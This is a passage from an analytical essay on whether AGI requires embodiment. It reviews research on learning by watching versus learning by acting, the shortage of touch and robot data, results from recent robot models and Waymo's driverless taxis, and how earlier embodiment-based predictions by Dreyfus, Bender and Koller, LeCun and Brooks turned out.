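Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) try to say more exactly what machines lack. Their paper, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, distinguishes between learning by observation and learning by action. Babies get used to the sounds of their native language mostly by listening, but they learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over until something works, rather than by copying adults.

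Learning from observation works well with huge amounts of data, but it makes it hard to tell causes from coincidences. Xie and Alanwar found a clear example in models that control robots. In scenes where only the instruction showed which task to do, one model did the right task in 97 per cent of trials. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had also indicated the task throughout training. When Xie and Alanwar changed the instruction in those scenes, a model of the same design never followed the new one. A single model trained on both kinds of scene scored almost the same, at 98 per cent and zero. A second design followed the changed instruction 28 per cent of the time. The network that confused "hand" with sand had the same problem, and acting could have separated the two clues in both cases.

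This argument for embodied learning is weaker because machines learn poorly through action. Dupoux and colleagues call such learning notoriously inefficient, since it often takes many attempts to learn even a simple task. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of ways a body can move, and robots and animated figures may have 200 to 300 independent movements to control. So giving today's methods a body would not by itself make them learn like children, and might make them slower.

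Dupoux and colleagues want to combine learning by watching with learning by acting. Watching can teach a system to predict what its actions will do, so that it needs fewer attempts, and acting can give it more informative things to watch. Their proposal adds a controller that decides when to watch and when to act, which engineers now decide before a model's release. The proposal is still a blueprint, and they expect it to need substantial research. It doesn't strictly require a body. The controller's inputs include pain and energy levels for embodied agents, but also signals such as surprise and uncertainty, which a purely digital system could have.

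### Touch and the missing robot data

Brooks's more recent argument, from September 2025, is about touch data. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets hold of, and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

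Companies that build humanoid robots hope to teach them dexterity by training a large network on many examples, the approach that worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that those three successes relied on technology people had already developed to record signals for other people. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs, and speech recognition systems use the same kind of processing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

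Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their robots on videos of people using their hands. Others record people steering robots by remote control, usually with little or no sense of what the robot is touching. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, estimates that such robots are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to pick up a match.

The films show how useful touch is to someone who has always had it. The woman still managed to light the match, so they don't show that dexterity is impossible without touch. But she had a lifetime of touch to help her plan, which a robot trained on video would lack. The amount of touch data is probably manageable. At the old estimate of a million bits a second, touch would supply a tenth as much data as the eyes, though hardly anyone has collected it. Brooks describes one attempt to start, in which Pulkit Agrawal's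 group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove. The hand copies the wearer's finger movements a few centimetres away and records what its own touch sensors detect.

The shortage extends to all robot data. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg called it a "100,000-year data gap", a figure based on how long a person would take to read the text that trains a language model. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they could collect data while they worked.

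Robots working in parallel can close a gap measured in years of experience much faster than its size suggests. If an hour of robot work taught as much as an hour of reading, 10,000 robots would need ten years to collect 100,000 years of data, and a million would need about five weeks. That assumption is generous, because a robot that packs the same box all day learns little after the first few hours. Still, the number and variety of robots in use matter more to the forecast than the size of the gap. Simulated robots could multiply the data further if simulated contact is realistic enough.

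### The claim that AGI must go through embodiment

Several writers conclude from arguments like these that embodiment has to come first. In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel criticises the plan to combine separate abilities in text, images and sound into one large system. He thinks this is sure to fail in the near term because the resulting system will not be able to do tasks such as sensorimotor reasoning, planning movements and coordinating with people. He would start with interaction with the environment and let image and language processing develop from it. His conclusion depends partly on how he defines AGI, since a system that fails at planning movements could still meet purely cognitive definitions.

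Tan and Jaiswal also give a reason unrelated to learning. There is no agreed test for AGI, so whether a system qualifies is a matter of judgement, and they argue that people will not be convinced by a system that has only language or has never succeeded in the real world. They may be right, but a delay in recognising AGI is different from a delay in building it. A system that did most office work would affect the world even if not everyone accepted it as AGI.

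Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, call embodied AI the necessary next step towards AGI. They argue that networks trained on fixed data cannot properly care about the truth, and so don't seek information that would correct them. In their view, an agent that had to keep itself running in a changing environment would learn why truth matters. It would also collect its own data, and could connect the sight of a thing with its sound because the two occurred together.

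Their idea of a body is unusually broad and includes anything that senses, affects and learns from its environment, such as an intelligent router that adapts to network traffic. They consider the programs that choose social media posts closer to embodiment than language models are, because those programs learn continually from what users do. A language model that worked as a personal assistant and kept learning from its user would be an embodied agent "within a symbolic realm". If that is enough, requiring embodiment is much the same as requiring a system to keep learning after release.

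### Paying for inefficient learning

Erdil accepts that the brain learns better than AI from the same amount of data, but does not think AI must match it. He estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ simple operations a second, which adds up to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already used more computation than this in 2024, and trained on far more data. Developers can therefore make up for inefficient learning with more computing power, as long as they can get the data.

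Suppose a driving system needs 200,000 hours of driving to learn, 10,000 times as many as a teenager. A fleet of 1,000 cars could record that much in just over eight days of continuous driving. The developer would have to collect this data only once, because every car could use a copy of the trained system, whereas each teenager has to learn from the beginning. Something like this has already happened to some extent. Brooks, who expects little of humanoid robots, writes that people now expect driverless taxis to drive in cities at a human level.

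This strategy works less well for rare events, since a fleet might drive for years before encountering a particular kind of accident. It also fails where nobody can collect the examples. This is a problem for dexterous work, but also for work that has nothing to do with bodies, such as psychotherapy and business negotiations, which leave few public records because they are private.

Text can also supply some of what people learned with their bodies, as in the reply to Dreyfus, but Xie and Alanwar think it leaves out the sensory content of words. They compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that a whole community shares. Text contains the numbers and the relations between them, and each reader supplies the content from their own senses. For example, some bakers tell beginners to knead dough until it feels like an earlobe. A language model can pass on this advice, explain what kneading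 does and suggest why a loaf failed to rise, but it cannot use the advice to decide when to stop kneading.

### Which tasks the argument reaches

The argument from touch applies most clearly to work like surgery, plumbing and car repair, which depends on fine control of force, something few recordings capture. It doesn't apply to all in-person work. Erdil notes that teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but their jobs don't demand complex perception or movement. Driving falls in between, because it requires fast physical prediction but cameras can supply most of the data.

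Mathematics, programming and contract law need little of what Brooks and LeCun say is missing. Many other computer tasks require some physical judgement, such as designing a staircase or working out from a customer's description why a pump is leaking. If the practical claim is right, models will make mistakes on these tasks that more text will not remove. But developers have other options, such as training on video and letting a model test its designs in a physics simulator. If these were enough to remove the mistakes, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

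Slow learning is a more general problem than the lack of touch, because it could affect office work too. A new accountant picks up an employer's unwritten habits within weeks, from fairly few examples. A model that learned nothing lasting from its own mistakes would be at a disadvantage, however many textbooks it had trained on. But the accountant learns those habits mainly from emails, meetings and corrections, and a model could receive all of these without a body.

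## What robots could do by late 2026

Despite the shortage of robot data, the companies attempting the hardest tasks now start with a network already trained on text, images, simulations or recordings, then train it further for particular jobs. Their results test the claim that a system must first learn through a body, and show how far physical skill lags.

### How a vision-language-action model works

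A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs movements for a robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. Its largest part is Gemma 3, a Google model that could already handle text and images and has 4 billion connection strengths. Physical Intelligence attached a smaller network, the action expert, with 860 million. Together they are hundreds of times smaller than GPT-4 reportedly was.

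The model controls a robot in a repeating cycle:

1. It receives the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds.
2. Gemma processes all of this. The action expert starts with 50 random commands for the robot's joints and refines them in five steps into a movement that suits the scene.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes most of the robots half a second or less. Then the cycle starts again with new images.

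To produce the training data, people steer robots through tasks by remote control, and the model learns to output the commands they gave. Training looks for the connection strengths θ that maximise

E[log π_θ(a | o, C)],

where a is the next stretch of recorded commands, o is the recent images and joint positions, C is the instruction and any other context, and E is the average over the training data. This makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, much as training a language model makes the recorded next word probable.

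Clumsy demonstrations used to be a problem, because a model trained on good and bad examples performs somewhere in between. Ai and colleagues kept the bad examples but labelled the data for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the model for top quality and no mistakes. They also added a world model with 14 billion parameters, which generates an image of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as an open fridge door. π0.7 then only has to find the movements that lead to that image.

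### New combinations of familiar skills

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could fold T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The training data included smaller arms folding laundry and the large arms doing other jobs, but no examples of the large arms folding anything. The model succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6 per cent of theirs.

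π0.7 did more than copy the demonstrations. People steering the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but with the large arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. But the comparison covers only first attempts, and the operators would presumably have improved with an afternoon's practice, while π0.7 improves only with further training.

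A second test was to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The robot fails if simply asked to do this, because the job has many stages and can take five minutes, but it succeeds when a person talks it through with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train a network that gives the instructions itself. On five tasks taught this way, the robot did roughly as well without a coach as with one, and nobody had to record any new movements. The wording of instructions matters a great deal. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher, Shi, describes an early air fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5 to 95 per cent after half an hour spent improving the explanation.

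It is unclear how new the task was. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data contained two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and that an outside dataset showed another arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. Putting a sweet potato in an air fryer is not very different. Ai and colleagues accept that, with such a large dataset, they cannot say for certain which tasks are new, but argue that this kind of generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces. They report success rates often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks, and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

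They also gave instructions that went against the training data, such as putting rubbish in a tub and dishes in the bin when robots in the data had always done the opposite. Earlier versions of the model struggled, much as Xie and Alanwar's did when the layout of a scene had always indicated the task. π0.7 did much better, although it needed the world model's pictures to move food from a microwave to a fridge when it had only seen the reverse. The improvement came with better-labelled data and help from a model that had learned from images and videos on the web, so fixing such failures may not require learning by acting.

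### Chores in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced the results of a larger trial in September 2026. It took robots running its Helix 2.5 model to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The company had trained the model on three chores elsewhere, with different toys, towels and bedding.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules for testing a humanoid robot on three household tasks. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with one minute allowed per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners nearly met. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the duvet smooth. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished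 the job or if a person had to step in for safety.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same training on the chores, but no earlier training on Index, the company's collection of recorded human behaviour. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Successes without Index | Successes with Index |
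| --- | --- | --- |
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying up toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's announcement gives 9 per cent for the first total, but the counts come to 8.

These scores understate how well the robot handles each object. Suppose it has the same chance p of putting away each of 14 toys, and that the attempts are independent. If it finishes the whole job 40 per cent of the time, then p¹⁴ = 0.40, and p is about 94 per cent. The same calculation for four towels gives 89 per cent each. But a chore is a long series of such steps, and somebody has to finish the job whenever a step fails.

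Index consists of videos that people upload through an app. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the app has had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and takes in 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, collecting the 100,000 years of video in Goldberg's data gap would take about 56 years. Infobae reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, so the robot's improvement probably did not come mainly from videos of people making beds.

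Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, has a wider range of abilities, but its announcement gives no success rates. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. It can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand capable of 22 independent movements. A separate model plans tasks that last several minutes and checks whether each step has worked. Parada says the robots still need to become faster and more precise to match human dexterity.

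### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the furthest along of the robots that do an adult's job in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By November 2026 it gave more than 500,000 a week and operated in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

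Crashes involving Waymo's taxis tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), which adds that about 80 per cent of the county's 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries and fewer than 1 per cent caused a suspected serious injury. The cars operate only in set areas and cannot yet pick up passengers at the city's main airport. LeCun is therefore still right that no car drives itself under all conditions, but Waymo's cars can do so under enough conditions to support a large business.

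In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robots for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) explain why moving around is easier to automate than handling things. A ten-centimetre error is harmless when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably. The success of driverless taxis is therefore compatible with Brooks's argument about touch, because driving well means avoiding contact with other objects.

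### Whether embodied learning has to come first

Spiegel proposed starting with interaction and letting language and vision develop from it. Most leading robot companies have done roughly the opposite, and it has worked better than training a separate model for each job. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task, based on 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

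But the evidence for starting with text is weaker than the evidence for pretraining in general. π0.7 did start from a model trained on text and images. Figure's trial is a cleaner experiment, because the two models differed only in their pretraining, but Helix 2.5 learned from human behaviour alone. Figure dropped the vision-language model that the previous version, Helix 02, had started from. The trial therefore shows that a robot can learn a great deal from recordings of people, but it doesn't show that training on text helps.

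As a critic could point out, the robot does rely on embodied experience, because the people in the recordings had bodies. But the claim in dispute is that a learner needs experience of its own. The robot did much better with Index than without it, whereas Held and Hein's passive kittens at first got little from experience produced by another kitten's movements.

However, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* finds that a robot model benefits from human video only after it has trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. With enough such training, adding the video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human data. *EgoScale* (2026) likewise trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, then on a small amount of matching data from people and robots. Robot data is therefore important to both methods, but much of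 it records people steering robots, so the model is still mostly learning from other people's choices.

The robots' own experience has mattered most for reliability. Physical Intelligence wrote in November 2025 that with demonstrations alone, it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time. The company therefore added human corrections and let the robot practise. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of robots that had improved in this way, and a version trained without recordings of robots working on their own did worse. In these systems, embodied learning refined skills the models had first learned from recordings. This fits Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's view that a learner needs both watching and acting, but not the view that acting must provide the foundation.

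The trials also measure only how much text and video help a robot to move, so they don't test the main claim of the embodiment objection, which is that moving helps a system to think. To test that claim, researchers could train one copy of a language model on a robot's experience and another on an equal amount of extra video, then ask both about unfamiliar staircases and suitcases. If the first copy did clearly better, that would support the objection much more directly than robots' failures at tasks such as folding towels.

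### How far physical skill lags

Helix 2.5 falls short of LeCun's 10-year-old. It completed only 56 per cent of its trials, even after training specifically for each chore, and Figure says that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News. In February 2026, before π0.7 and Helix 2.5, Rivière and Denain judged that robots had shown only some of the skills needed to cook a simple meal or assemble flat-pack furniture. Robots were two to ten times slower than people at housework.

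Robots do much better when the work hardly varies. Rivière and Denain describe one from the company Dyna that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. Coping with different homes, objects and jobs is harder, and the ability to do so separates general intelligence from a narrow skill. Robots' lag is therefore more relevant to AGI than it would be if they were merely clumsy.

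Even so, as with the coffee test, a failed chore doesn't show whether the planning, the control or the hardware was at fault. In the air fryer test, the robot failed without coaching but succeeded once someone told it the steps, so the fault was in its planning. A better language model might fix that without the robot getting any more practice at moving. It would help less with a robot that drops a toy while putting it in a basket, a task the robot has trained for and that needs no complicated plan.

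### Language models as robot engineers

A language model can also help with robots by doing an engineer's job. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes work by Goldberg's group in which AI agents write a control program from ready-made parts for seeing, grasping and planning movements. The agents run the program in a simulation, find the part that fails and change it, so nobody has to retrain a whole network. On one benchmark, the resulting program performed nearly as well as one written by human experts.

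Simulation lets a robot practise thousands of times without wearing anything out or needing someone to reset the scene. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, the network that controls the whole body of Figure's robot learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and from reinforcement learning in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Practice in simulation counts as embodied learning, though it takes place inside a computer.

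Small errors in friction, weight or stiffness can make a program that works in simulation fail on the real robot. Building an accurate simulation also takes engineers a lot of work, and Goldberg's group has tried to automate it. They gave a leading AI model a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar, along with physics software. The model built a simulation of the scene, and agents used it to improve the control program before the real robot ran it. In one trial the robot knocked the bar over, because the video did not show how heavy it was. Vafa and colleagues' network had a similar problem with the masses of planets. One gentle push would have revealed the bar's weight. This is a clear example of something a system can learn more easily by acting, though learning it would not take years of physical experience like a child's.

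Lorica also reports a commercial test by Ambi Robotics, whose robots work in warehouses. Agents analysed 500 events from the robots' work and developed three possible improvements in about ten hours. The company then tried all three on working robots for ten days. Two made the robots slower. The third increased output by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30 per cent of its American fleet.

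### Adding a body late

These results suggest a way to reach AGI in which the body comes near the end:

1. Developers train a model on text, images and recordings until it reasons and writes programs well.
2. The model helps to build simulations and control programs, which speeds up robotics.
3. A general robot model adapts to each new body with little extra data. Parada says that a small version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

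If this works, someone could accept that AGI needs a body and still expect AGI soon. The argument would fail if reasoning had to develop from bodily experience, as Brooks believed in 1990, because the model in the first step could never become good enough to help with the second.

In the third step, a new robot body needs few examples because people have already collected a great deal of data from other robots and trained the model on it. The evidence for the second step comes mostly from narrow industrial jobs, and Lorica warns that humanoids and open-ended handling of objects are much harder.

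Critics can add that software cannot make up for missing hardware. π0.7 folds shirts using only cameras, joint positions and simple two-fingered grippers, so some fairly delicate work is possible without a sense of touch. But Figure says touch sensors and palm cameras are what let Helix 02 pick out single pills, which supports Brooks's view that the finest work needs touch. Batteries are another limit, as Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours.

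Physical testing also takes time. Ambi's agents developed their changes in ten hours, but the trials took ten days. A more capable agent could not have made the warehouses run faster. More robots could test more changes at once, but that again requires buying hardware.

Safety may slow the adoption of robots most. A burn can't be undone, whereas a software agent that breaks a program can usually restore the old version. A 6 per cent failure rate that is tolerable when a robot picks up toys is unacceptable when it handles pans of hot oil. Gulf News points out that a household robot would have to work safely around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. Gemini Robotics 2 can stop a robot when somebody comes too close, and BMW put up extra barriers when it tried an earlier Figure robot in a car factory, according to Market Business News. Even driverless taxis, which already work, will take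 "a long time" to expand substantially, according to Lyft's finance chief in Sriram's Reuters article *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. He blamed hardware, regulation, operational problems and a backlash against AI.

Most of these obstacles are more serious for a company selling robots than for a laboratory that wants its model to learn from acting. The company needs thousands of cheap machines that are safe around toddlers, while the laboratory could manage with far fewer, more expensive ones behind a barrier, plus as many simulated bodies as its computers can run. The obstacles therefore give good reason to expect a long wait for Replacement AI, which has to do people's physical jobs, but weaker reason to expect one for AGI in the cognitive sense.

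## Predictions drawn from these arguments and how they turned out

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them himself every New Year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) shows the original wording of each prediction beside what happened. Few other critics have been so careful, but several named something that a machine without a body, or without real understanding, would fail to do.

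| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome | Did it rest on a missing body or missing content? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Programs that count through possible moves will stall well short of mastery at chess | A program beat the world champion in 1997 | Only partly. His main point was that experts don't think this way |
| Dreyfus, 1972 | Machines without bodies will not match people at recognising patterns such as speech | Neural networks learned to do this in the 2010s | Yes, a body |
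| Bender and Koller, 2020 | No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | GPT-3 could add much larger numbers the same year | Yes, content |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A system that has learned only from form cannot help someone fight off a bear | Chatbots now give sensible advice, but they have learned from more than form | Yes, content |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model that learns only from text will know that an object on a pushed table moves with it | GPT-3.5 knew this within a year | No. He thought text lacked the information |
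| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxi service will take people anywhere they like in part of a major US city before 2032 | Waymo offered something very close by 2024, with remote human help | No |
| Brooks, 2018 | No such service will reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities by November 2026 | No |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot will give elderly people physical help with several tasks before 2028 | None had by mid-2026 | Partly. The work needs a fine sense of force |

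### Chess and speech

Dreyfus is famous for a chess prediction that he denied making. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. He maintained that he had only described the programs of 1965, which is true of that remark. But he had also argued that counting through moves was a dead end, because the possible continuations multiply with every turn. He thought chess masters sense which part of the board matters and examine only a few moves there.

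Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on examining about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It beat the best conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about how a strong player can avoid checking so many positions, but a program learned to do this without a body.

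His 1972 forecast about speech and other patterns did depend on his argument about the body, and it was wrong. It is the clearest case in which one of the main defenders of the embodiment objection drew a testable prediction from it and the prediction failed.

Dreyfus's opponents were worse at predicting dates, however. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true, and the theorem prediction had certainly not come true by 1967. Anyone who relied on Dreyfus in the 1960s would have made better forecasts than someone who relied on Simon, though Dreyfus's reasons later turned out to be wrong. Today's critics could likewise be right about the timing of AGI even if their reasons are wrong.

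### A sum and a bear

To see how a real system would do in the octopus's position, Bender and Koller tried some prompts on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". The claim covered language models of any size, including future ones, trained only to predict text.

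OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference in July. GPT-3 had also learned only by predicting text. After a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. It can't have memorised many of the answers, because OpenAI found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text. Three plus five was well within its ability, though it had not fully mastered addition, since it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

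This result counts against Bender and Koller's explanation as well as their forecast. They thought language models could not do sums because the models had no access to arithmetic outside the text. But GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in having more parameters (175 billion, compared with 774 million in the version they tested) and learning from more text. If a lack of grounding had caused GPT-2's wrong answers, GPT-3 should have given wrong answers too, because it had no more grounding.

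The bear prediction is harder to score. GPT-2's output included advice to strap the sticks to your chest, and to punch the bear with one before running to the store. When the prompt attributed the advice to Crocodile Dundee, the output was to hug the bear and die. Chatbots now give advice closer to standard safety guidance, such as not running and holding up the sticks to look bigger. But they have also been trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so Bender and Koller's argument does not cover them.

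That exemption is fair, but it makes the argument much less relevant to AGI, because even a proof that pure language models can never understand anything would not show when other systems will reach AGI.

### An object on a table

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves whatever is on it, however powerful the model became. He believed that no text in the world explains this. ChatGPT came out that November, running on GPT-3.5, which had been trained on text written before the interview, and it answered correctly when people asked it about the table.

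LeCun underestimated how much people write about everyday physics. Physics textbooks often describe crates on accelerating lorries, and stories describe objects sliding, spilling and staying put. A model can combine these descriptions to handle his table example, even if nobody has described that exact case. But a system that can give the answer in words may still be unable to predict whether a particular vase will topple when someone pulls a particular table. LeCun's comparisons with a teenager learning to drive and a child filling the dishwasher have held up better, because those tasks require a machine to act.

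The prediction also had little to do with bodies. In the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Yann LeCun says that babies learn how the world works mostly by observation, since they can hardly act. He also thinks YouTube has enough video for a system to learn how to be a cat, as long as somebody selects the right videos. He does believe that a machine will have to act to learn what causes what. People can learn some of this by watching others, but he doesn't see how to build that ability into a machine. Curiosity, by contrast, "just makes the process faster". These are mostly practical claims about how machines learn, and GPT-3.5's answer about the table does not refute them.

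### Scepticism that fared better

Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the thing happens before that year, so it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. This makes his record look a little better than it is. But other people had promised that the same things would arrive much sooner. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

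Brooks most recently marked his forecasts in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He gave early verdicts on seven more, which leaves 19 open, all dated 2030 or later. He had predicted that no robot before 2028 would be able to help elderly people with tasks such as getting out of bed and using the toilet, or carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door. He counts both forecasts as correct because he has seen no convincing demonstration of either ability. He also says that nobody has shown a robot coping with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home. Figure later ran a trial in 30 homes, but its three chores did not test the robots on stairs. Brooks's forecast had also allowed for a laboratory demonstration from 2026 onwards.

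His clearest miss is the driverless taxi. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he had ruled out before 2032, and that it came eight years early. He still does not count the forecast as wrong, because people help the cars remotely. He puts the service in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not quite what companies had promised.

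Waymo's cars do get help from remote staff. When a power cut in December 2025 darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions but sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers blocked busy streets. But the original prediction did not mention remote staff, and passengers do ride with nobody at the wheel, so an outside judge would probably mark the prediction wrong.

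Brooks's forecast about 50 cities now looks a little less safe too. In mid-2026 he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year, so it would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. It had reached 15 by November, so it would now have to grow a little more than threefold, which is still unlikely in one year.

Brooks's forecasting record is good evidence that physical products spread more slowly than their makers promise, but it is little evidence about whether thinking needs a body. Brooks says he was predicting how fast research ideas develop, how fast hype grows, and how fast new technology spreads through the economy. The same approach worked for electric cars and space tourism, where the embodiment objection doesn't apply. He expected electric cars to stay below 30 per cent of American car sales until at least 2027, and they made up less than 8.5 per cent in 2025.

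One of Brooks's newer forecasts, that robot hands in practical use will still be "pathetic" compared with human ones in 2036, does depend on embodiment. Since 1991 he has distinguished embodied robots from those that are merely *situated*, which respond directly to what is happening around them. A robot face that holds a conversation is situated but has no physical dealings with its surroundings, while a warehouse robot that people can grab and steer is both situated and embodied. Brooks calls current humanoids "just apps with legs and arms" because he thinks companies train them in ways that ignore or cancel out forces and inertia.

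*An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Elon Musk's rival forecast that Tesla will start selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027. Both forecasts could be right, because Tesla could sell Optimus even if the robot is still clumsy.

One of Brooks's mistaken predictions was too optimistic about software. He expected a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context to be in use by 2025. He thinks this has not happened, because language models still lack a lasting memory that they update as they go, which a robot body would not give them.

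### Proofs and programs by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

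Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the main open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The problem concerns linear programming, a method for finding the best way to divide limited resources. For example, a bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cakes for a fixed amount of flour and oven time. With *n* products and *m* limits, earlier efficient methods guaranteed an answer within a number of steps that depended on *n*, *m* and the number of digits in the figures. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm guarantees an answer within a number of arithmetic steps that is polynomial in *n* and *m*, however long the figures are. The mathematician Stephen Smale included this problem, along with the Riemann hypothesis, in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the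 next century.

AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks involve reading unfamiliar code, forming a plan, testing it and recovering from mistakes.

These results refute any forecast that such work requires a body. Dreyfus implied such a forecast when he claimed that all intelligent behaviour depends on bodily know-how, and Brooks implied one in 1990 when he held that reasoning would be easy only after machines could move around and sense their surroundings well. Turing guessed better in 1948, when he listed mathematics among the fields that would suit a "brain" without a body.

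A mathematician with a body, Levent Alpöge, steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although by his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also learned mathematics from the writing of people with bodies. The results therefore leave open whether a mind with no bodily experience anywhere in its history could have invented mathematics, but they show that a system can learn mathematics from people's work and then go beyond it, which is enough for a forecast about AGI.

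The results provide much less evidence about meaning. Searle assumed perfect answers, so he could accept the proof and still deny that Claude understands it. Bender and Koller's argument is also unaffected, because the leading models practise on problems where a program checks their answers. Someone who thinks symbols need grounding could say that models have done well in mathematics and programming because this kind of grounding is so easy to provide there.

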